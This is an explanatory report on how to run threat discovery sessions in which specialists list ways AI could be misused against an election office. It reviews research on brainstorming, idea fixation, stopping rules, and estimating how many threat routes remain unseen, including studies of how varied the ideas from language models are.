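Deciding which ideas were the same took a lot of work, because a pool of 290 ideas contains 41,905 possible pairs. Kornish and Ulrich gave raters overlapping lists of about 80 ideas and asked them to group similar ideas and mark those that were essentially identical. When a pair counted as identical only if at least 70 per cent of the raters who saw it said so, 87 to 96 per cent of the ideas in each pool were distinct. With a 50 per cent threshold, 69 to 87 per cent were distinct. The classroom topic, the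 narrowest, had the most repetition at both thresholds.

So people working apart may duplicate each other less than feared. However, each student supplied only about five ideas and had training in generating them. Twelve specialists trying to list every threat they can think of to one election office should expect more overlap, because their topic is narrower and they will include the obvious threats. Their convenor can still accept the overlap, since merging a few copies of "cloned voice" takes less time than holding a meeting to prevent them.

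A low rate of repetition is also not evidence that a group has the right people. Kornish and Ulrich estimate how many distinct ideas an unlimited number of "comparable idea generators" would eventually produce on each topic, so the estimates don't cover ideas from other kinds of people. For surgical instruments, they note, schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would each produce a different set of ideas. Schoolchildren could keep producing new ideas for hours without reaching one that a surgeon would consider basic.

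Kornish and Ulrich also found no sign that unusual ideas were more valuable. Ideas with more close neighbours received higher ratings in five of ten tests, and isolated ideas did not do significantly better in any of them. The correlations were tiny, at .064 or less. One reason they give for expecting common ideas to do well is that many people may think of the same product because they share a need.

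That reason doesn't apply to threats. An attack route that everyone can think of may well be dangerous, since attackers can think of it too, but it is also the most likely to be in the threat model already. A rare route is less likely to be there, but a reviewer can't assume it is valuable just because it is rare.

### Going deeper instead of longer

The chance model assumes that people can't improve their odds on the next idea. Rietzschel doubts this. People tend to start with whatever comes to mind most easily, which is also what comes most easily to everyone else. If they stay with one part of a topic after using up the obvious ideas about it, they should reach less common ones. Exploring a small area thoroughly would then improve their odds.

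He tested this in three experiments, later published as *Relative accessibility of domain knowledge and creativity* (2007). Students brainstormed ways people can improve or maintain their health. Before they started, some of them answered four open questions about one part of the topic, such as nutrition: how much attention they paid to it, how they compared with other people, whether they ought to do more, and how important it was. The experimenter presented these questions as a study of attitudes so that students would not connect them with the brainstorming.

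In the first experiment, 93 students worked alone for ten minutes. In the second, some of the 94 students also saw other people's ideas on the screen as they worked. In the third, 148 students worked in pairs, either together or in separate rooms, for 20 minutes. The table compares students who had thought about nutrition beforehand with students who had not. A higher score means a more original idea, and the maximum is 5.

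| | Preparation | Total ideas | Share about nutrition | Originality of nutrition ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Nutrition questions | 16.3 | 32% | 1.44 |
| | None | 16.7 | 18% | 1.19 |
| Second experiment | Nutrition questions and nutrition ideas on screen | 19.2 | 69% | 2.10 |
| | None | 14.7 | 16% | 1.28 |
| Third experiment (pairs) | Nutrition questions for both | 34.1 | 39% | 1.79 |
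| | None | 51.6 | 18% | 1.41 |

In all three experiments, students who had thought about nutrition devoted a larger share of their ideas to it, and those ideas were more original. The average originality of their whole lists did not change significantly. The number of ideas students wrote was almost uncorrelated with average originality (.08 in the first experiment and −.01 in the second). Both findings are consistent with the chance model, and a researcher who looked only at whole lists would have missed the effect of depth.

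The evidence for depth is suggestive but not strong. Even the improved scores are near the bottom of the scale. The results for hygiene, another part of the topic, were much less consistent, partly because most of the students in the first two experiments had no ideas about it. The more original ideas also tended to be less feasible, and unworkable routes don't improve coverage. In the third experiment, preparation on nutrition reduced the pairs' total output by about a third.

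Some related evidence comes from real problems. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive-Search Processes, and Creativity* reports on 230 solutions from a science contest platform. People whose expertise was further from the problem had more creative solutions if they searched in a focused way. The contestants chose how to search, so focused searching may not have caused the creativity.

People who explore one part of a topic in depth also tend to have fewer ideas about the rest. In the second experiment, students given both kinds of nutrition prompt had about half as many ideas on subjects other than nutrition as students given neither. One person can't explore every part of a topic thoroughly in ten minutes, but a group can divide it up. Rietzschel describes a 1996 experiment by Dennis, Valacich, Connolly and Wynne in which people who worked through the parts of a problem one at a time had more ideas,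 and more good ones, than people who received the whole problem at once. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe also found that people had more creative ideas when the problem was narrow, in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*.

Depth should matter more for specialists than for students. A student who thinks hard about nutrition soon runs out of things that other students don't know, but the clerk has years of detail to go through. A convenor could ask her to describe the last six weeks before an election, week by week, before she lists any threats. This is similar to what Rietzschel did with his questions, and it takes perhaps fifteen minutes.

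### One excellent idea or a complete list

Whether the goal is finding the best idea or coverage, the advice is to have people write alone before they talk. The advice for the two goals differs on whom to invite and where to spend the remaining time.

Girotra and colleagues found large differences between individuals, and suggest that if these persist, an organisation might screen for the highest performers and use only them. That could be sensible for a company that wants one excellent product, but it could be a serious mistake in a threat discovery session. If the former clerk writes eight entries, six of them dull, while a security engineer writes thirty good ones, screening on average quality or output would remove the clerk, and the session would lose her idea about the paperwork flood.

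The same applies to the second hour. To find the best idea, the specialists should return to the area that has produced the strongest entries, because another excellent one is most likely there. To improve coverage, they should turn to areas where the list is thin and someone in the room has knowledge they haven't used yet. If the list has thirty entries about intrusions and two about the post room, the clerk's next ten ideas are probably worth more than the engineer's, even if most of the clerk's are useless.

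## When should a session stop, and how much has it missed by then?

A threat discovery session should stop when continuing would find too few new routes to justify the specialists' time. People are bad at judging when this happens. They tend to stop when ideas become hard to find, although their late ideas are often more unusual than their early ones. They also rarely notice how much is missing from a list that looks complete.

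### Later ideas tend to be more original

Psychologists call this rise in originality the serial order effect. Christensen, Guilford and Wilson first demonstrated it in 1957, in experiments that Beaty and Silvia (2012) describe in *Why do ideas get more creative across time*. Adults spent 12 to 16 minutes on each task, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object or titles for a plot, and drew a line under their latest answer every two minutes. Their answers became more creative over time. The published curves are less reliable than this basic result, because Christensen and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than 6, 8 or 10 answers, depending on the task.

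Beaty and Silvia used statistical methods that let them keep every participant in the analysis. They gave 133 students ten minutes to type creative uses for a brick, and a computer recorded the time of each answer. Three raters then scored the creativity of every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it or when. The students averaged 13.6 uses, most of them in the first few minutes. Output fell steeply after the second minute, while creativity scores kept rising and levelled off only slightly towards the end.

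Shaw and Ramirez found the same pattern in mathematics, where an idea has to fit the problem, much as a harm route has to fit how an election office works. They gave 155 students eight minutes to find as many strategies as they could for one task. Later strategies were harder to find, but raters judged them more creative.

### Does time help, or a change of approach?

The older explanation comes from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, who in 1962 described creative thinking as movement through associations in memory. Close associations come to mind first and remote ones later, so a person has to think of the ordinary uses of a brick before reaching the strange ones. If this is right, a convenor can do little except allow enough time.

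Beaty and Silvia think deliberate control matters more. In their account, people improve because they drop a poor strategy for a better one, leave a category they have used up, and learn to ignore the obvious answers that keep coming back. They cite a 2007 study by Gilhooly and colleagues, who had people think aloud while listing uses for an object. About 97 per cent began by recalling uses they already knew. Most later switched to something more productive, such as mentally taking the object apart and finding uses for the pieces, but many never did.

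To compare the two explanations, Beaty and Silvia also gave their students six tests of fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The improvement shrank as intelligence rose, and the highest scorers began with ideas about as good as their later ones. Intelligence should make little difference if ideas improve only because associations take time to spread. The highest scorers took no longer than others to type their first answer, so they weren't silently waiting for the obvious ideas to pass.

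Beaty and Silvia acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they measured neither strategies nor the spread of associations. *Neural correlates of serial order effect in verbal divergent thinking* (2017), a study of brain activity, also supports a role for control. Brain activity changed between the earlier and later parts of the task only in people who were worse at suppressing unwanted responses. Control and the spread of associations probably both contribute.

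The difference matters because a convenor can teach a strategy in a minute. Specialists who list threats to an election office will probably start by recalling attacks from the news, just as people listing uses for a brick start with the ones they already know. The convenor could instead ask them to break the office's work into steps, choose one, such as opening the post, and consider how someone could use AI to make it fail. They might then reach some of the less obvious ideas sooner.

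### How large is the effect?

The serial order effect is easy to reproduce but small. Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026), in *"Robust" but Tiny*, reanalysed 4,752 answers from 202 people who listed uses for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope. Later answers were more creative on all three measures, which were human ratings, rarity and a computer measure of how remote an answer was from the object. But an answer's place in the sequence explained at most 3.5 per cent of the variance in creativity. Barbot and colleagues calculate that it explained about 5 per cent in Beaty and Silvia's study and less in most of the other studies they review.

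People in the reanalysed data had only two and a half minutes for each object, so their answers are weak evidence of what happens after an hour. Still, the small effect is a reason not to expect much from extra time alone, and most late ideas will be ordinary too. A person's results also varied a lot from one object to the next, so a convenor can't use one exercise to identify "late starters" and give them more time in the next.

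The effect may also work differently for specialists, because researchers measure originality against the answers of similar people. The county clerk's busy week might be one of the first things any clerk would think of, and it is rare in the session only because she is the only clerk there. Her first ten minutes could produce routes that nobody else would reach in three hours, so the convenor shouldn't dismiss early entries as obvious.

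### Why people stop too early

Lucas and Nordgren (2020), in *The Creative Cliff Illusion*, compared people's predictions of their own creativity with their actual performance in eight studies. People consistently expected their creativity to decline during a session, the opposite of the serial order effect, but it generally stayed constant or improved. In one of the studies, people who knew a lot about the subject made the same mistake. Expertise in elections or computer security is therefore unlikely to prevent the twelve specialists from making it.

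*Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking* suggests that people may make this mistake because they take a falling number of ideas, or a growing feeling of difficulty, as a sign that their ideas are getting worse. In Beaty and Silvia's experiment, a student who judged by the number of ideas would have concluded after three minutes that the best ideas had already come.

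Difficulty also has a more direct effect on the decision to stop. In the memory-search model from *How the group affects the mind*, failed searches help determine how long people persist, how satisfied they are, and how much they enjoy the task. Someone who has just failed several times in a row will therefore tend to give up, and will probably remember the session as a poor one.

Stopping after a run of failures is a sensible rule, but not a very accurate one. Suppose a specialist stops after five failed attempts in a row. If each attempt still has a 20 per cent chance of producing a new route, the chance that five in a row fail is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so she would often stop too soon. Failures are also better evidence about the area she is searching than about the whole topic. If she fails five times to think of another computer intrusion, she has good reason to move to another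 area, such as the post room, but little reason to end the session.

A slowdown in ideas is just as ambiguous in a group. Diehl and Stroebe note that, according to other researchers, even group members run out of ideas long before a session ends. Stopping once ideas become scarce would save time and lose few ideas. Stopping then suits an advertising team better than specialists who need rare routes, because the few late ideas probably include a disproportionate share of the rare ones.

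A convenor who ends the session when quality drops could also stop too early. Barbot and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ahn and colleagues in which people wrote ideas alone and then shared them in a group. The quality of the shared ideas peaked early and then declined, the reverse of the usual pattern. Ahn and colleagues attributed this to people sharing their best ideas first to make a good impression. In a round like this, contributions would get weaker even though people's lists might still hold routes that nobody else had. Collecting the full written lists avoids this problem.

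### Running dry is not the same as finishing

A session could end with large gaps even if people stopped only when they ran out of ideas. The most detailed evidence comes from Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma, who studied how people generate possible actions and explanations before making a decision. The US Navy funded the work, and in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, Gettys (1983) traces his interest to conversations about threat detection and crisis prevention. He argued that there was little point in choosing carefully from a list of options that was badly incomplete.

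In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could continue to attract and keep talented graduate students. The students knew the subject from daily experience and believed a departmental committee would use their ideas. There was no time limit. When a student ran out of ideas, the experimenter asked for more, and the session ended when the student ran out again. Most sessions took around 90 minutes. Each student then had at least a week to write down further ideas in a log book.

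The sessions produced 364 suggestions and the extra week added only 28, so the students had run out of ideas, or very nearly. But after the researchers merged duplicates, the group's combined list contained 180 different actions, and the average student had thought of 26 of them, about 14 per cent. The most productive student had thought of 63, or 35 per cent, and the least productive 11.

Running out of ideas is therefore good evidence that a person can add little more alone, but it doesn't reliably show that the topic has been covered. The average student gained about two ideas from an extra week, but could have gained more than 150 from the other eleven students' lists.

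Many of the missing ideas were minor, however. The researchers sorted the actions into a few broad areas, and even the weakest student covered four of them. Ten of the 12 students suggested the highest-rated action, giving students more money. Engelmann and Gettys considered the results good, and much better than those of undergraduates in earlier experiments, who had averaged 12 actions on a different problem. Such gaps would matter to an election office, though perhaps not to a department that needs a few good policies.

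The earlier undergraduates weren't simply lazy, since neither the number nor the quality of their actions improved when Gettys and his colleagues offered substantial payments in one of those experiments. Knowledge may not explain the graduates' better results either. They again did better than undergraduates in a second experiment, on a problem where their training was of little use. They also scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. Some specialists may know a great deal but be poor at listing it, and they might produce more in an interview than on a blank page.

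Mehle (1982), in *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, asked experts and novices for possible causes of a car fault. Both groups had difficulty producing a complete set, and both were too confident that the true cause was among those they had listed.

### When a list looks complete

Specialists often start from an existing threat model, so they also need to notice what somebody else left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice such omissions in 1978, using a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches and then into more specific causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results.

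The tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Ninety-three students saw the full tree and estimated what percentage of failures belonged to each branch. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw trees with three main branches removed. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

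People who noticed that branches were missing should have assigned those failures to "other". On the full tree, for example, students assigned 39.0 per cent of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 per cent to "other". On the pruned tree, which left out those three branches, "other" should have risen to 46.8 per cent. The researchers later repeated this version with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one.

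| Who | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | Expected if people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures suggest that experience helped somewhat. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics closed about 41 per cent of the gap between the full-tree figure and the expected one, while the students closed only 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were small, however, and the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

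In a second study, students who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. An incomplete threat model could similarly hide particular routes and make an election office look safer than it is.

Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate three explanations, which would call for different remedies:

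- Availability: the missing causes don't come to mind. Specialists should then write their own lists before they see the threat model.
- Ambiguity: people may count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. The convenor should then define the categories more clearly.
- Credibility: people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The convenor should then present the threat model as unfinished.

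All three remedies take little enough effort to use together. The experiment differs from a threat discovery session in an important way, because people estimated percentages and nobody asked them to name the missing branches. A mechanic who gave "other" too low a percentage might have named the ignition at once if asked what the diagram lacked.

### Prompts that recover what people leave out

People often leave out things they know and consider important. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them personally. The participants then marked every objective on a longer list that was relevant to them. They had left out nearly half of the objectives they marked, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had listed.

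People probably left out most of these objectives because they couldn't recall everything they wanted unaided. Some may have ticked objectives they didn't much care about, since ticking an item is easier than producing one, but the high importance ratings make this an unlikely explanation for most of the omissions.

The same three researchers tested remedies in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). People might miss objectives because they never consider a whole category, or because they stop before listing everything in a category they did consider. Giving people the names of categories increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality. So did challenging them to find more while warning them that important objectives were still missing. A challenge without the warning helped less.

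After the specialists first run out of ideas, a convenor could use both the warning and the headings. The convenor might warn them that groups like theirs usually miss a large part of the list. Some headings could come from the office's work, such as deadlines, suppliers, temporary staff and post. Others could come from a list by Slovic and colleagues of things that experts tend to overlook when they assess risks, including human error, how the parts of a system work together, how people react to safety measures, and single events that disable several protections at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, for example, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

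Headings can also do harm, because a tidy set of them is a kind of fault tree, and specialists may assume it is complete. It is probably safest to have them start with a blank page, then show them the headings, and then ask what fits under none of them. The clerk's flood of paperwork might come up only in answer to that last question.

### Estimating what is still unseen

Even with good prompts, the convenor needs to judge how many routes are left to find, and can get a rough idea from the overlap between the specialists' separate lists. There are probably few left if nearly every route appears on several lists, and many if most appear on only one. Asking the specialists how complete the list is won't help much, given how confident Mehle's experts were.

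Suppose the twelve specialists separately write lists with 120 entries in all. After merging duplicates, the convenor has 60 distinct routes. Of these, 30 appear on only one list, 12 on two lists, and 18 on three or more. These numbers are invented, but two standard formulas can turn them into estimates.

The first is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It gives the chance that the next entry would be new as the number of routes named once, divided by the number of entries:

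30 / 120 = 25%

To see why, imagine removing one of the 120 entries at random. In 30 cases out of 120, its route would disappear from the list, because nobody else had named it. The next entry is about as likely to name a route that no other entry names, so there is about a 75 per cent chance that its route is already on the list. A thirteenth specialist much like the others, who also wrote ten entries, would add two or three new routes.

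The convenor can use this to decide when to stop. The session should continue if two or three new routes are worth another specialist's time, but it should probably stop if a later round of separate lists brings the figure down to one new route in every 50 entries.

However, 75 per cent is not the coverage of the list. It describes entries, and common routes such as the cloned voice account for many of those. To estimate the number of missing routes, the convenor can use Chao2, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. With *m* lists, *Q₁* routes that appear on exactly one list and *Q₂* that appear on exactly two, the minimum number of unseen routes is about

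((m − 1) / m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂) = (11 / 12) × 30² / (2 × 12) ≈ 34

The formula follows from a model in which a route has the same chance *p* of appearing on each list. The route has a chance of (1 − p)^m of appearing on none, mp(1 − p)^(m−1) of appearing on exactly one, and (m(m − 1) / 2)p²(1 − p)^(m−2) of appearing on exactly two. If *p* is also the same for every route, combining the three expressions gives Chao2 exactly. If some routes are harder to think of than others, the expected number of unseen routes is higher than the formula gives, so the result is a minimum. With at least 34 routes unseen, the true total would be at least 94, and the 60 on the list would cover at most about 64 per cent of it.

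The estimate depends heavily on how the convenor merges duplicates. Suppose a stricter reviewer decides that 12 of the 30 routes named once are really six routes, each described by two people in different words. That leaves 18 routes named once and 18 named twice, and the estimate falls from 34 to about 8. Two people should therefore merge the lists separately, and the convenor should report the range between their estimates.

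Both formulas also need independent lists. If the specialists type into a shared document, they will avoid repeating one another, almost every route will appear only once, and the estimate will be far too high. If no route is named twice, the formula can't give an estimate because it would divide by zero. If the specialists have all just read the same threat model, they will name the same routes, the estimate will be too low, and the topic will look nearly exhausted. The convenor should collect separate lists before any discussion or shared reading, even if the group later works together.

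The specialists' different backgrounds cause a subtler problem, because the model wrongly treats the ballot printer as no less likely than the clerk to name a route through the post room. A route named only once might be hard to think of, or it might be easy for the one person who knows about it. If each of the 30 routes named once was known to only one specialist, who had a 90 per cent chance of listing it, only about three such routes are missing. If the chance was 50 per cent, about 30 are missing. The twelve lists look the same in both cases, so Chao2 no longer gives a dependable minimum.

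Inviting a second person from the same background would help tell these cases apart. If two former clerks each list ten routes through the daily work of the office, and five appear on both lists, the simplest estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. Their combined list has 15, so about five are missing. If nine appear on both lists, the clerks have probably listed nearly everything that people like them would think of, and the convenor can spend the remaining time elsewhere.

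These formulas cannot count routes that nobody present could know. If none of the twelve specialists has worked in a post room, no list will include routes through it, and the estimate will be the same whether there are fifty such routes or none. Even if the specialists continued until every route they had listed appeared on at least two lists, which would bring the Good–Turing chance of a new route and the Chao2 estimate of missed routes down to zero, they could still have missed fifty routes through the post room.

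## Do examples widen or narrow what people think of?

People who see examples tend to have more ideas of the same kind, so similar examples narrow the search, while varied ones can lead people to areas they would have missed. Many organisations already have a list of risks, so the convenor of a threat discovery session has to decide whether the twelve specialists should read it before, during or after writing their own.

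### Engineers who copied the flaws

Psychologists call it fixation when people's ideas narrow towards examples or solutions they have already seen. Jansson and Smith demonstrated it in design work in 1991, in experiments that Smith describes in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*. They asked engineering students to design a bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people, or a cheap coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Half of the students saw a sample design first. They produced as many designs as the other students but were far more likely to use the sample's features, including the bad ones.

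The sample coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a leaky straw. The experimenters pointed out these faults and told students not to use either feature, but students who had seen the sample used them anyway. The sample measuring cup lacked a necessary overflow device, and students who saw it tended to leave the device out too. The original paper, *Design fixation*, also found the same effect in an experiment with 13 professional engineers from one company.

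The result about the missing overflow device is probably the most worrying for threat discovery. Specialists who read a risk list can try not to repeat its entries, but they can't easily see what it lacks. If the list has no routes through the post room, they may not think of any either, much as the mechanics overlooked the missing branches of the fault tree.

### Creatures with tails

Copying may have been a reasonable shortcut for the engineers, since a flawed cup is still a partial solution. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) used tasks with no problem to solve. They gave students 20 minutes to invent creatures for an Earth-like planet and another 20 to invent toys. Before each task, some students looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail, and the example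 toys all involved a ball, electronics and a lot of physical activity.

In the first experiment, with 94 students, those who had seen the examples gave tails to 37 per cent of their creatures, compared with 15 per cent among those who hadn't. They included a ball in 31 per cent of their toys, compared with 11 per cent. Students invented about three creatures and three toys each, with or without examples, so counting ideas would not have revealed the effect. In the second experiment, with 91 students, a delay of 23 minutes between the examples and the task did not significantly reduce the copying.

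The third experiment tested whether instructions help. Smith and colleagues told one group that such examples restrict creativity, and asked for creatures as different from the examples as possible. They told another group that the examples were among the best ideas so far, and asked for similar ones. Each row of the table shows the results for 20 students.

| | Creatures with a tail | Creatures with four legs | Average for all three features |
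|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Examples only | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| Examples, and a request to be different | 53% | 22% | 33% |
| Examples, and a request to be similar | 62% | 39% | 44% |

Asking students to be different did not reduce copying. The apparent increase, which is the difference between the second and third rows, was not statistically significant. Students copied more when asked to copy, which suggests that the others had not been copying on purpose.

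Marsh (1996), in *How examples may (and may not) constrain creativity*, found the same copying in three further experiments. People can also pick up a theme from examples without copying any details. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999) showed people example creatures whose shared features all suggested hostility, and people gave their own creatures hostile features that none of the examples had. If every entry on a risk list involves a skilled attacker, specialists may therefore think of more skilled attackers, even without repeating any entry, and may miss threats that take very little skill, such as the clerk's flood of paperwork.

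Both research teams chose examples that had a lot in common, which probably made the effect easy to detect. A real risk list is usually more varied and may have a weaker effect.

Other researchers have had more success with warnings. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) found that people told to avoid an example's specific faults copied no more than people who had seen no example. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave the 1991 design problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that first learned about fixation copied fewer elements. A warning takes a minute and may help, but the convenor shouldn't rely on it.

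### Other people's ideas as examples

In a meeting, the examples people see are their colleagues' ideas. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes a 2011 study by Kohn and Smith in which students spent 20 minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. Nominal groups, made by pooling the ideas of people who worked alone, had more ideas and covered more categories than groups of four whose members read one another's ideas in a chat window.

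In a second experiment, each student had one partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters. The partner sent between one and twenty ordinary ideas from the most common categories, such as food and transport. Students who received many of these ideas explored fewer categories and rarely reached the uncommon ones, and their own ideas were less novel. Their total number of ideas did not change significantly, because they had more ideas in each category they considered.

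Smith explains fixation as an effect of memory. Each time people recall or read something, it becomes easier to recall again, and everything else becomes relatively harder to recall. In memory experiments, people who have learned a list of words recall fewer of them if the experimenter supplies some of the words as hints.

Suppose ten routes are equally likely to come to a specialist's mind next, at 10 per cent each. She then reads three of them, which makes each of those three times as likely to come to mind as any of the others. The three now have a combined chance of 56 per cent, and each of the other seven drops to about 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why intending to avoid the examples may not be enough. She can reject a route she has read only after it comes to mind, and by then it has used up an attempt.

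If this account is right, a break should help, because the effect of recent reading fades. In Kohn and Smith's third experiment, some students received common ideas during the first half of the session. Among them, those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task had 86 per cent more ideas in the second half than those who worked without a break, and explored 57 per cent more categories. The break made no difference to students who had not received the ideas. However, the dissertation on which the paper is based, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, describes the findings on breaks as mixed.

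### When examples widen the search

The common ideas in Kohn and Smith's experiment came from a few popular categories. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2002), in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, varied how many categories the example ideas came from, and compared people who saw examples with people who saw none. Ideas from many categories led people to produce more diverse ideas, while many ideas from only a few categories led them to produce more ideas per category. Seeing ideas also helped people switch categories faster, which would be useful to a specialist who has run out of ideas in one area.

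The two sets of results are fairly consistent, since in both cases people followed the categories they were shown. A list with thirty entries about computer intrusions and two about the post room would probably draw specialists towards intrusions, while one with three entries from each part of the election office's work might lead them to consider parts they had forgotten.

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories, but their ideas were more novel. This resembles Rietzschel's findings about students who thought about nutrition first.

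That is a good trade for a single designer who needs one original product. It is worse for twelve specialists who all read the same examples. Each might have rarer ideas than before, but their combined lists would probably cover fewer areas.

The meta-analysis also indicates that unusual examples increase creativity more than common ones. *The impact of examples on creative design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011) similarly proposed that some types of example restrict ideas and others stimulate them. But in a 160-person experiment reported in *Cognitive and social comparison processes in brainstorming*, seeing common ideas, or a large number of ideas, helped people produce more of their own. A longer list is not what the specialists need most, so if the convenor wants to use a few entries as prompts, the oddest ones are probably a better choice than the cloned voice.

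Examples may also affect some specialists more than others. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that Purcell and colleagues reused several of the 1991 design problems and saw fixation only when an example relied on principles from the designer's own field. An entry about network intrusion might therefore narrow the security engineers' ideas while hardly affecting the clerk's. Seeing the list early would then do less harm than the experiments with students suggest, because it would most affect people whose field it already covers. The clerk could still conclude from a list full of software attacks that ideas about paperwork are unwelcome.

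### Near and distant examples

Showing people ideas far from their own may lead to the most surprising combinations, but the memory-search model of Nijstad and Stroebe implies that such examples should be more useful once people are stuck. While someone is still having one idea after another in an area, a distant example may pull them away too early.

*Semantically Far Inspirations Considered Harmful?* (Chan, Siangliulue and colleagues, 2017) tested both views with 245 online workers, who had eight minutes to invent themed weddings. After each idea, software showed most of the workers words that were close to it or far from it in meaning. For a football wedding, "season" was close and "toga" was far. Workers could press a button for new words, and the researchers treated each press as a sign that the worker was stuck.

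| Words shown while ideas were flowing | Words shown when stuck | Typical gap between ideas | Novelty of best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64 seconds | 0.88 |
| Distant | Distant | 86 seconds | 0.64 |
| Close | Close | 74 seconds | 0.67 |
| Close | Distant | 77 seconds | 0.88 |
| Distant | Close | 89 seconds | 0.79 |

People who saw distant words while ideas were flowing had significantly longer gaps between ideas than people who saw no words. Their ideas were not significantly more novel, and those who always saw distant words had slightly less novel ideas, though this could be due to chance. No kind of example beat showing no words on any measure, even when people saw close words first and distant words once they got stuck.

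The experiment gives stronger evidence against interrupting people than for any particular remedy. Only about half of the people with access to the button pressed it, so many never saw the words meant for people who were stuck. Chan and colleagues also warn against applying the results to longer sessions or more knowledgeable people. For the election session, the safest reading is that specialists should get examples when they ask for them and otherwise not be interrupted.

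### Suggestions from AI

A language model can give specialists a new example every few seconds. The examples are often good, but they tend to resemble one another.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4 with ideas from students on a product design course. The products had to be for college students and cost less than $50. Potential buyers liked GPT-4's ideas better on average, and its ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth. But GPT-4's ideas were less varied as a set, and Terwiesch and colleagues found the same weakness when they reanalysed three earlier studies of AI and creativity.

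GPT-4 dates from 2023. More recent models in the comparison produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. Several techniques brought AI almost up to the human level:

- pooling ideas from different companies' models;
- asking a model to reason step by step;
- giving it randomly chosen personas or design constraints;
- having it propose solutions to needs that people had identified.

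Asking AI for more ideas also helped. Its coverage of possible ideas kept rising between 100 and 1,000 ideas and almost reached the human level, but it still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored. Those areas matter most in a threat discovery session. A thousand AI-generated routes could include nearly everything written about election security and still miss the clerk's busy week if nobody ever wrote about it.

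Letting AI agents discuss their ideas doesn't seem to be a good way to add variety. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write research proposals. Their estimate of how many truly different proposals a set contained rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3 when groups grew from three agents to seven, and groups whose agents communicated more converged sooner. The convenor should probably run several models separately and pool the results, as with people.

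The effect of AI on a person's own ideas depends on what the AI does. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people in the UK for new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. In three of the conditions, people first wrote an idea alone and then worked on it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers measured how much each idea differed in meaning from the average first idea, before and after the AI's help. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas' quality.

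| What the AI did | Change in distance from the average idea | Quality compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the idea | −0.09 | Higher |
| Offered suggestions | −0.03 | No clear difference |
| Offered analogies, then asked questions | +0.07 | Higher |

Rewriting improved quality the most but made people's ideas more alike. In a sample of 20 conversations, 90 per cent of people accepted the rewritten version without developing it further. When the AI asked questions, people had to do more of the thinking and reported more mental effort. However, the AI in that condition also drew analogies from other fields and explained what car sensors can do, so questions alone may not explain the gain. A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, supported the main findings.

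GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is also an old model by now, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The tendency to accept a finished text comes from the people using the model, and a better model might well strengthen it. If the specialists use AI, they should write their own lists first and then have it ask them questions. A question such as "What else arrives at the office that week?" leaves the clerk to answer from her own experience.

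### When to show the existing risk list

The specialists should probably write their own lists first, then read the existing risk list, and then write again.

Showing people the list at the start could keep them from thinking of some rare routes. It would also make their separate lists more alike, which would spoil the estimate of how many routes are still missing. Seeing the list does help people understand what kind of entry the convenor wants, and it saves them from writing down routes the organisation already has. But the convenor can explain the scope and level of detail without it, and merging duplicates afterwards takes little time.

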